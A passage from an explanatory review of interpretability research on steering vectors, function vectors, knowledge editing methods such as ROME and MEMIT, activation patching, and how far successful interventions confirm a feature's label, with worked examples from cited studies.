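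This comparison favours the clue vector somewhat. An input embedding is normally used at the start of the network, and later layers may not process it the same way when it is added at layer 11. The researchers also tested the embedding difference at the layer and strength they had chosen for the clue vector, although they report that no other setting made it work well. The results show that adding a word's identity this way disrupts a sentence, but they don't show that every word-specific direction would.

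The clue vector isn't purely a concept either. Every list for "bank" ends where the model is about to answer "bank", so the average can include a push towards that word as well as its financial meaning. The vector also had a narrow range. When built from "treasury" and "bank", it reliably replaced "treasury" with "bank", but where the model would otherwise have written "lender" or "branch", the output shifted to some other related word. Averaging vectors built from five related words helped. The average vector scored 0.59 on openings that suggested related words not used to build it, so it had some effect beyond its original word pairs.

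### Vectors tied to the format of their examples

A vector can also carry the form of the answers in the prompts used to build it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations between words, including antonym, synonym and plural, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

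They built function vectors from the attention heads that did most to restore the right answer when the worked examples were scrambled. They also looked for heads that gave similar outputs for prompts involving the same relation, whatever the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning of a difference of averages. In all four models, the five highest-ranked heads for function vectors were different from the five highest-ranked for concept vectors.

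In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. Function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across relations. The average for concept vectors was 0.55, so they carried less information about format, but still some.

Opiełka and colleagues compared the effects of antonym vectors on prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation and ended with a new word. After "salty", the unsteered model favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most with antonym vectors, in percentage points.

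| Examples behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French tokens are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. So the function vector from French examples carried both the antonym relation and a preference for a foreign language. The vector from multiple-choice examples mostly carried the opening bracket of answers such as "(d)". The first row alone gives no reason to prefer one kind of vector over the other as a representation of "antonym".

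In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors built from English examples moved the model towards the Spanish antonym. This is stronger evidence that they represent the relation, because they could easily have moved the model towards an English word instead. But the concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors that matched the format, and they had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that is already in the prompt rather than introduce one.

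Function vectors still work well after some changes of wording. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks in six models with eight differently worded prompts per task. For the most successful tasks in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a vector with a new wording lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. This is consistent with the results on multiple choice, because "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =" should both be followed by the word "cold", while a multiple-choice question should be followed by a bracket.

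Nadaf also found that vectors with over 90% steering accuracy could produce an incoherent list of words when passed through the unembedding. The 2023 function vectors mostly produced sensible lists, such as plural nouns for the plural task. The two studies built their vectors differently, and Nadaf's worked best in layers 2 to 8, where many later layers can still transform them. A vector that produces an incoherent list may therefore still carry word information that the unembedding can't decode directly.

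### Counting more than the named word

The model's output separates word steering from concept steering better than overlap with the unembedding does, since that overlap can miss what later layers do. If a vector labelled "coffee" moves the concept, it should also make "espresso" and "latte" more likely in prompts where they fit the grammar, along with descriptions that name no drink, such as "something hot to wake me up". If only "coffee" becomes more likely, the vector is mainly steering a word, and if "coffin" does as well, it is probably steering a string of letters.

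Comparing probabilities is better than counting words in a few samples, because a synonym that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% has become ten times as likely but will still rarely appear. It also helps to try several coefficients. If the ratio of "coffee" to "espresso" stays about the same as both rise, the vector favours neither word. If the ratio grows exponentially with the coefficient, "coffee" will eventually crowd out its synonyms, as "Imagine" does in the first table.

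Synonyms that appear after "coffee" in the same text are weaker evidence, since the word itself may have prompted them. A researcher can avoid this by measuring the first word after the prompt, or by blocking "coffee" during steering and checking whether the model still writes about the drink.

Synonyms alone can't show that a vector carries a concept, because it could overlap with the output directions of a dozen English words. Results in other languages make this explanation less likely. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, built translation vectors from English paired with French, German or Spanish. In three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, these vectors moved correct translations up the model's ranking in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Steering towards French words alone wouldn't do that.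 The ranking is a lenient measure, though, since a word can climb from 10,000th place to 5,000th without appearing in the output.

Checking outputs in several languages is also more informative than checking whether vectors are similar. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors for classifying emotions, built from five languages, had cosine similarities with each other of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is consistent with a shared representation of the task, but the vectors would also be nearly parallel if they all promoted the same answer labels.

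Subtracting a vector is the same test in reverse. If the vector carries the concept, subtracting it should make synonyms and paraphrases rarer along with the named word. That did not happen in the funeral prompt, where "casket" replaced "coffin" and the scene stayed the same.

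## Why knowledge edits spread between similar names and words

A knowledge edit changes the model's weights, so it stays in effect for every text the model reads afterwards, whereas steering stops when the researcher stops adding the vector. Developers might use an edit to update a fact without retraining the model. The edit should affect only one subject, but the most common methods identify that subject by the hidden state at the end of its name, and that state partly reflects how the name is written.

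### A layer as a store of keys and values

These methods edit the part of a layer that works on each position separately. This part turns the hidden state into the activity of several thousand neurons, a vector $k$. It then multiplies $k$ by a matrix $W$ and adds the result to the hidden state. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats $W$ as a lookup table in which $k$ is the key and $Wk$ is the value stored under it. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the key at the last token of "Darrieux" should retrieve a value that leads later layers to predict "French".

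The paper's editing method, ROME, replaces one such value. It worked best at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers. To get the key $k_e$, ROME puts various random texts before the name and averages the neurons' activity at that last token. It then searches for a value $v_e$ that makes the model give the new answer, such as "English". Finally, it computes a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v_e$ for $k_e$ while changing the values of existing keys as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the existing keys and $C = KK^\top$, the solution is

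$$W' = W + \frac{(v_e - Wk_e)\,(C^{-1}k_e)^\top}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_e$ gives exactly $v_e$. Researchers estimate $C$ from ordinary text, such as Wikipedia. The inverse of $C$ reduces the weight of patterns that many keys share, which makes the edit depend less on them.

ROME edits one fact in one layer. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many facts at once by minimizing the total squared error over old and new keys. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. It works from the lowest layer to the highest, at each step dividing the remaining change equally among the layers left, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes. Like ROME, it takes the key from the last token of the subject.

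### How much of an edit reaches another name

The new matrix also acts on every other key. For another subject with key $k_j$, the value changes by

$$(W'-W)\,k_j = p\,(v_e - Wk_e), \qquad p = \frac{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}$$

So $p$ is the share of the intended change that lands on the other subject. At $p=0$ that subject is unaffected, and at $p=1$ it gets the whole change. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived this coefficient and simplified it by whitening the keys, which means rescaling the space so that keys vary equally in all directions. If $\tilde k = C^{-1/2}k$ is a whitened key, then

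$$p = \frac{\tilde k_e\cdot \tilde k_j}{\tilde k_e\cdot \tilde k_e}$$

Suppose whitened keys have three coordinates. The first represents a surname ending that two people share, and each of the other two represents something specific to one of them. If the keys are $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,0,1)$, their dot product is 4 and the squared length of the edited key is 5, so $p=0.8$ and the layer's output for the other person changes by 80% as much as it does for the edited person. If the ending counts for less and the keys are $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,0,2)$, then $p$ is 0.2. The probability of a wrong answer also depends on what later layers do with the change.

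After $n$ edits, the value for an unrelated subject has moved by the sum of $p_i\,\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the intended change in edit $i$. Many of these changes should partly cancel, because Hu and colleagues report that $p$ averages about zero. They also write that the sum grows linearly with the number of edits, but that would be true if the changes all pointed the same way. With 1,000 edits of equal size and a $p$ of 0.01 each, the total is 10 times one edit if they all align, but only about 0.3 times one edit if their directions are random. Even slow growth can eventually do damage. When Hu and colleagues kept editing GPT-J with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts gradually fell, and it finally forgot them.

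### Mayakovsky and Bukovsky

To measure $p$ in real models, Hu and colleagues took 128 facts from CounterFact, a standard collection for testing edits, and compared the keys of their subjects in 11 models. In the first layer of GPT-J, $p$ between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" was 1.00. According to the formula, an edit in that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's to French. Hu and colleagues conclude that such pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge.

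Both men were Russian writers, so we can't tell from this pair alone whether the cause is meaning or spelling. Other pairs from the same 128 facts help separate the two causes. Hu and colleagues list the 20 highest values for GPT-J, the lowest of which is 0.07, so any unlisted pair has a value of 0.07 or less.

| Pair | Related in meaning? | Same ending? | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | both Russian writers | yes | 1.00 |
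| Windows 8.1, Mac OS X 10.1 | both operating systems | yes | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000, Honda S2000 | no | yes | 0.13 |
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Nikolay Nekrasov | both Russian poets | no | at most 0.07 |
| Windows 2000, Windows 95 | both Microsoft operating systems | no | at most 0.07 |

Spelling explains the interference in the table much better than meaning does. Two Russian poets hardly interfere with each other, and one version of Windows interferes more with a Honda sports car than with another version of Windows. All seven pairs with a value of 1.00, including "Pierre Trabaud" and "Patrick Rambaud", end in the same letters.

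GPT-J's design explains why the values are so extreme. Each layer runs attention and the key-value step in parallel on the same input. In the first layer, that input is the token's embedding, so the key depends only on the last token. Any two names that end in the same token therefore have identical keys in that layer. "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000" end in the same digits but probably not in the same token, because one "2000" follows a space and the other follows a letter.

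In GPT-2, attention comes before the key-value step, so earlier parts of the name can affect the key even in the first layer. For the smallest GPT-2 model, $p$ was 0.98 from Mayakovsky to Bukovsky and 0.87 the other way. The two values differ because the formula divides by the squared length of the edited key.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, and an edit there may behave differently. By that layer, attention in several earlier layers could have added the rest of the name to the last token's hidden state, so the two Vladimirs' keys should be less alike. The 1.00 shows that spelling can completely determine a key, but not how far a normal ROME edit would spread from one man to the other.

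Interference generally shrank as models grew. In the smallest GPT-2, $p$ was 0.61 between the phones "Nokia N70" and "Nokia N80" and 0.68 between "Windows 2000" and "Windows Vista", while in GPT-J both were at most 0.07. GPT-J differs from GPT-2 in design as well as size, but Hu and colleagues found the same trend within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. They measured it with kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the average and a few lie far from it. Kurtosis would be high even if a handful of pairs were at 1.00 among thousands near zero, so the trend describes typical pairs better than the worst ones. The Mayakovsky and Bukovsky keys were, if anything, more alike in GPT-J than in the smaller models.

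### Several facts about one subject

Two facts about the same person share a key almost by definition, so $p$ between them is close to 1. Suppose one edit changes a basketball player's team and a second changes his citizenship. The second edit replaces the value that the first one stored, and the search for the new value isn't designed to preserve the first answer. Making both edits in one batch doesn't solve this, because the layer then has to return two different values for one key. Without other constraints, minimizing the squared error gives their average, $(v_1+v_2)/2$, which may produce neither answer. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) found that edits succeeded less often when the keys in a batch were closer together.

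Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, tested this with a dataset of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. They applied six editing methods to three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. ROME, MEMIT and the similar method PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. The other three methods were hardly affected, but they were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

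They also compared sequences whose first and last edits had the same subject with sequences whose first and last edits had different subjects. The first edit scored much lower when the subject was the same, so later edits were evidently damaging earlier ones. In GPT-J, the cosine similarity between two keys for the same subject was close to 1.

Since these facts share both a name and a person, the result doesn't show which matters. A better test would use a subject with two names. If an edit about Mark Twain left the model's answers about Samuel Clemens unchanged, the key would depend on the name rather than the person.

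### Protecting one sense of a word

Ambiguous words are the opposite case, with one written form and two meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa used ROME to change a model's prediction for one sense of a word and measured how much this damaged its predictions for the other sense. Each entry of a ROME key is the activity of one neuron, and Ait Hou and Hwa had already sorted these neurons by how well they separate a word's senses. Sense-blind neurons respond about equally to both senses, so they make the keys for the two senses overlap.

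They therefore restricted ROME's update to the weights attached to sense-selective neurons. In the example with keys $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,0,1)$, leaving the shared first coordinate out of the update would reduce $p$ from 0.8 to 0.

The real improvement was much smaller. Shielded edits had a selectivity of 0.540, compared with 0.519 for standard ROME and 0.512 for edits to the sense-blind neurons alone. The gain over standard ROME was only 0.021, or about 4%, though it is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). The largest gain in any layer was 0.046.

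Ait Hou and Hwa don't define the selectivity score or give the number of edits, so it's hard to say what a gain of 0.021 means in practice. If 0.5 meant that an edit affected both senses equally, all three kinds of edit would barely distinguish the senses. The order of the scores supports their account, and since restricting the edit to blind neurons made selectivity slightly worse, the gain can't come simply from changing fewer weights. Their earlier probes also give reason to expect a small gain, because they could identify the word from any group of neurons, so shielding one group leaves plenty of information about the word's identity in the rest of the key.

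### Similar wording and unrelated facts

A good edit should carry over to paraphrases but not to other subjects. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) gives the example of an edit to "What is the twin city of Detroit". The edit should also apply to "For Detroit, tell me what twin city it has", but not to "What is the twin city of London", even though the London question is worded more like the original.

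Rizwan and colleagues tested whether hidden states group prompts by meaning or by wording. Each test used an original text, a paraphrase, and a distractor with similar wording but a different meaning. The model passed if its hidden states for the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the one for the distractor, which would happen a third of the time by chance. They tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models trained to compare texts.

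The two specialized models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor names a different person or thing. They did poorly on image captions that differed in a single attribute or relation, such as "open pizza boxes" and "closed pizza boxes". The general models did worse on CounterFact when Rizwan and colleagues compared only the last token's hidden state instead of the average over all tokens. Using the last token may be unfair, because in one of their examples the original and the distractor both end in "from" while the paraphrase ends in "to".

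General models failed most often around the middle layers, where linear probes were also least accurate at identifying the input token. So wording can still affect the hidden state even when a probe can't recover the word. The tokens' hidden states also take up the fewest effective dimensions around this depth. In Gemma 3 12B, probes for word senses became less accurate there too. This casts some doubt on the idea that the wide gaps between senses measured in the middle layers of other models show that those layers represent meaning more clearly.

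The same bias affects tools that use hidden states to grade summaries. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write 500 texts that reused a news article's words but were about something else. BERTScore, a common automatic grader, rated the off-topic text at least as highly as the human-written summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to the text, did so in 20%. The task put the real summaries at a disadvantage because they are very short and often use words that aren't in the article.

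They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another, using the knowledge-editing method AlphaEdit, which starts from a ROME or MEMIT update and removes whatever would change the values of a protected set of keys. They then asked about subjects they hadn't edited. Some prompts reused the wording of an edit but replaced the name with an unedited one, while others asked about the same unedited names in very different words.

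| After 2,000 edits | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| An edited answer among the top 20 tokens | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| An edited answer among the top 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| An edited answer among the top 100 | 14.2% | 7.2% |

An "edited answer" here is any new answer that the edits introduced for the same kind of fact, such as a place of origin. Edited answers appeared in the top 50 or top 100 about twice as often when the wording was similar, which is the table's best evidence that edits spread through wording. They rarely ranked near the top, so the spread usually disturbed the model's answer without replacing it with an edited one.

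Most of the damage did not depend on similar wording. The top token also changed for almost half of the differently worded prompts, and similar wording raised that share by only 7.3 percentage points. Some of that increase may reflect differences in how natural the prompts were. A language model had written the differently worded versions under a long list of restrictions, and the original model may have assigned higher or lower probabilities to its answers on them.

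The experiment also provides no evidence about similar names, because both columns use the same names. When a prompt starts with the subject, as in "Andrew Durante is originally from", the key at the name doesn't depend on the words that follow. The extra damage in such prompts must therefore arise at later tokens. This can happen because the edited matrix acts on every token, including "originally" and "from", not just on the name for which the edit was computed.

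### Asking for the same fact another way

Edits usually look successful because researchers test them by prompting for the same answer in nearly the same way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used two other kinds of prompt in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. After editing a model to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, they checked whether it still completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also asked it whether it was true or false that her mother tongue is English.

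They ran these tests on nine methods related to ROME, making 2,000 edits per dataset. The table shows the range across methods for Llama 3 8B. Higher numbers are better except in the middle column, where lower is better.

| Dataset | New answer when asked as in the edit | New answer after "not" | Judges the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 46–77% |
| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 60–71% |
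| Wiki-CounterFact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 46–66% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 16–34% |

When Liu and colleagues instead made the edit with a negated sentence, such as "is not English", and then asked the ordinary question, the model still answered "English" in 76 to 86% of cases on Multi-CounterFact. They take these results as evidence that editing relies on shortcuts that link a name to an output word and bypass the meaning of the sentence.

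The way these methods compute keys helps explain this result. A left-to-right model processes "Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not", so the key at the name is the same in both sentences. The edited layer adds the same push towards "English" at the name, and only later processing can take "not" into account. It sometimes does, as on Wiki-CounterFact, where the new answer followed "not" at most 8% of the time. This contradicts the paper's claims that every method collapses on all four datasets and that this error is usually more common on Wiki-CounterFact than elsewhere.

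To interpret the negation test fairly, we would also need a baseline from before the edit. If the original model often continues "is not" with "French", then it handles negation badly in general, and the edit didn't cause the failure. Liu and colleagues don't report this baseline.

The true-or-false test avoids the problem with negation, and the edits still did much worse on it than when the model only had to produce the new word. The drop was larger in Qwen2.5-7B, which judged 27 to 37% of the new facts on Multi-CounterFact to be true. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat. When a model had called a statement true before the edit, Liu and colleagues excluded the statement if the model still called it true afterwards, but counted a failure if it switched to false. They also give no comparable score for facts the model learned in ordinary training. Even so, the gap on MQuAKE is too wide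 for these problems to explain easily.

An edit can also fail when the prompt leaves out the subject's name. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Given "The famous tower in Rome is called the", the model continued with "Colosseum", and the post reports the same pattern in many other examples. Without the tokens "Eiffel Tower", nothing in the prompt produces the edited key. The test isn't conclusive, because models also have trouble reversing facts learned in training. A prompt could avoid the reversal by describing the tower by its iron frame and builder, instead of naming it, and then asking which city it stands in.

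## Whether a successful intervention confirms the label

The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome worked on the usual prompts but failed on one that didn't name the tower. A feature's label can pass an equally narrow test. Researchers often check a label by steering with the feature, and they accept the label if the output changes as expected. Ronge and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who turned features up and down to "see if they changed model outputs in intuitive ways".

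### From steering to the label

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part has to be active on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it has to change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. On this view, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and if removing it makes the network fail at sums it used to get right.

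For a feature labelled "coffee", the argument goes as follows:

1. The feature is active on texts about coffee.
2. Turning it up makes the model write more about coffee, and turning it down makes it write less.
3. A part of a model that does both represents coffee.
4. So the label "coffee" is correct.

The argument is strong because it requires both kinds of evidence. A feature can be active on every text about coffee without affecting the output, and a direction can make the model write about coffee without being active on text about it. Freiesleben used the two conditions to criticize claims about image classifiers, in which researchers had linked as many as 37 units to "airplane" although an overlap of 4% was enough to count as a match. He writes that a network whose units met both conditions would convince him.

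Premise 3 is the weak one. The activation condition covers instances of the concept but doesn't exclude other things that might activate the part. A feature that responds to every word containing "coff" meets this condition whenever a text uses the word "coffee". It also meets the other condition, because a model that can't write "coffee" will write less about coffee.

Freiesleben recognizes this kind of confusion. He notes that if basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures, a concept vector for "basketball" may represent orange instead. He also holds that having a concept includes being able to tell what it doesn't apply to. Adding that requirement to the conditions would repair the argument, but the support for the label would then come from cases like "coffin", not from steering the model towards coffee.

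### Coffee, coffin and the odds

A result supports one explanation over another only if the two give it different probabilities. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that a feature tracks the concept of coffee, $S$ the hypothesis that it tracks the string "coff", and $E$ the result of a test. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

Suppose a researcher considers only these two hypotheses and thinks $C$ is four times as likely as $S$, so each row starts from odds of 4:1. The probabilities below are invented.

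| Result of suppressing the feature | Probability if it tracks coffee | Probability if it tracks "coff" | New odds | Chance that it tracks coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of coffee disappears | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4:1 | 80% |
| "Coffin" disappears from a funeral story | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.22:1 | 18% |
| "Coffin" stays in the story | 0.95 | 0.1 | 38:1 | 97% |

The intervention succeeds in removing talk of coffee, but this result doesn't change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. Twenty more prompts about drinks wouldn't change them either if both hypotheses predicted the same results. A single prompt about a funeral changes the odds a great deal, whatever the result.

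The drop to 18% depends heavily on the 0.05 chance that "coffin" would disappear even if the feature tracked coffee. In the Llama example, almost any strong push might have replaced "coffin" with "casket". If that chance were 0.5, the new odds would be 2.2:1 and the concept reading would still be 69% likely. Researchers can estimate this chance by pushing the model equally hard in random directions.

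Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by appearance or weight. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts can assign a direction to just one of them.

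### Effect, use and label

Successful steering directly supports only the claim that a direction can affect the model's output. It does not by itself show that the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes, or that the label correctly describes what the direction tracks. To show that the model uses the direction, researchers also need evidence that its ordinary variation from text to text affects the output. To support the label, they need to test it against rival descriptions.

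Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for refusals. If changing a hidden state makes a model refuse a request, changing that state affects refusals on the prompts tested, but the state may not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

They also argue that establishing a feature's meaning requires counterfactual evidence about what the model would have done on a particular input after a different intervention. Such evidence wouldn't be enough for the coffee feature. Even if we knew everything the model would have written after "My favorite drink is", we couldn't tell whether the feature means coffee or "coff", because both readings predict the same text. The choice of prompt matters more here than the kind of causal evidence.

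### Patches that work through an idle pathway

A direction can also change the output in the expected way when the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patching, an intervention that copies part of a hidden state from one text to another. Given a direction $v$ of length 1, the hidden state for text B receives text A's value along $v$:

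$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Their smallest example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output doesn't use $h_1$. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is always 0 when the network runs normally, so only $h_3$ carries the number to the output.

Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that leaves out $h_3$, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had copied the input. The two inputs differ in $h_1$, which does not otherwise affect the output, and the patch turns that difference into a change in $h_2$.

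Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John together and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". To do this, it tracks whether the repeated name came first or second when the two were introduced. They trained one direction to carry this information in the neurons of layer 8 and another in the layer's hidden state. Earlier research had found that those neurons contribute little to the task.

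| What they patched | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons | −8% | 0% |
| The trained direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A drop above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Patching all the neurons slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction in their activations cut that preference almost in half. Removing the part of the direction that later steps ignore eliminated most of this effect, which suggests that the patch acted through a normally idle pathway. Makelov and colleagues think such pathways may also explain why a knowledge edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

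Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as ordinary facts about information spread over many neurons. They argue that the test for an idle pathway also rejects good directions. In the small network, the good direction $h_3$ also has a part that does not affect the output. They calculate that removing this part and patching along the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives 1.8 instead of 5.

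The calculation is wrong because the remainder has a length of about 0.45, while the patching formula requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but the rescaled patch gives 5, which removes the loss entirely. The test still fails in this network because the idle-pathway direction also gives 5. The output depends on only one direction of the hidden values, so both remainders point the same way. GPT-2's layer has many output dimensions, so the test can be informative there.

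Their other objections are stronger. They argue that an intervention that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, since GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. They also point out that the drop in preference can be large even when the probabilities barely change, such as when one falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That didn't happen here, because GPT-2's average preference for the right name was about 33 to 1, and a drop of 46.7% would leave it at roughly 6 to 1. The effect is real, but usually too small to change the answer.

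In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have learned only to produce one answer, and argue that researchers should train directions on many examples and test them on others. Researchers should test labels the same way, because a direction that produces "coffee" after one prompt may do nothing else.

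When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the hidden-state direction flipped about 70% of the answers and the direction in the neurons flipped about 4%, close to the original figures. The two groups therefore largely agree on the results but disagree about whether the weaker effect counts as a discovery. On either view, the effect of a patch doesn't by itself show that the model normally uses the direction.

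### What activates a feature and what it does

A sparse autoencoder feature reads with one vector and writes with another, so a description of what activates it may not describe its effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared each feature's reading vector with the model's embeddings to see which input tokens it recognizes, and its writing vector with the unembedding to see which output tokens it promotes.

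In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in early layers recognized a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none promoted a coherent group of output tokens. The share recognizing a coherent input group became negligible after the first third of the network, and in the last layer over half of the features promoted a coherent output group. The relation between a label based on activating texts and the feature's effect on the output therefore varies with depth.

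Liu and Deng then switched off features that promoted coherent groups of tokens. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, this changed the associated token's score more than switching off a comparable feature did. The result confirms that the features promote particular tokens, but not that they represent the tokens' meaning. Liu and Deng call these features "semantic", but one of their measures gives higher scores to groups of similarly spelled tokens. One feature that qualified promotes "ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc", which look much more like variants of a string than expressions of a concept.

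A feature can steer a property that never activates it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial model that represents 22 known properties in 8 dimensions. Because it has fewer dimensions than properties, the model sometimes gives two properties opposite directions, $d$ and $-d$. An autoencoder feature that reads and writes along $d$ is active only for the first property, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. But subtracting $d$ is the same as adding $-d$, so steering the feature in the negative direction produces the second property.

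Bal found five such pairs. Ablating the feature had no effect on the property that never activated it, but steering with the feature changed that property far more than any other. In a well-trained autoencoder, features closely matched the directions of all 22 properties, but two of those features were never active when their property was present. In a badly trained one, this was true of 17 of the 22. When Bal applied the audit to GPT-2, only seven of 83 concepts had a closely matching feature, and one of those features was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

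Steering a feature and observing what activates it can support different labels for that feature. Earlier work cited in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) found that features seldom score highly both for responding to a concept and for producing it in the output.

### One feature at several strengths

Researchers usually test a label at a single steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend testing at several strengths. At each strength, the researcher steers with one feature, with several features together, and with random directions that distort the hidden state by the same amount.

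One test of this used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", after statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The model was asked eight questions about its identity, 12 times each.

| Steering coefficient | Answers containing a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% |
| −500 | 72.9% |
| 0 | 87.5% |
| 500 | 34.4% |
| 1000 | 0% |

Turning the feature down reduced disclaimers, as the label predicts, but so did turning it up. At a strength of 500, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection" when asked whether it was sentient. Much of this change may be damage, because only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

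A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. A coefficient of −200 lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of the answers were still free of heavy repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but if every answer used "we", 61.1% had both. The drop in disclaimers fits the label, but the change of voice doesn't follow from it. The direction may concern how the model refers to itself, including its disclaimers, although 36 answers to three prompts are weak evidence for this.

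Ronge and colleagues saw similar shifts in Llama 3.1. A feature labelled as about tennis changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8. These are single samples, but someone who had tested the tennis feature only at 2 would have accepted its label.

Random directions help separate the effect of a feature from the effect of any large intervention. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three of Qwen's features together, some of the texts filled up with meaningless codes, as in a recipe whose main ingredient was "Tomato Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions and none of 360 for five other sets of three features. The choice of features therefore mattered, not only the size of the intervention.

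However, the random directions reduced the variety of words in the output by about a third. When steered text is compared only with unsteered text, changes that strong steering in any direction would cause can therefore look like evidence for the label.

### Mathematical concepts that hardly steer

A correct label can also fail a steering test. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts, such as groups and rings, in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each vector was the average hidden state at the end of texts about the concept, minus the average over all the concepts.

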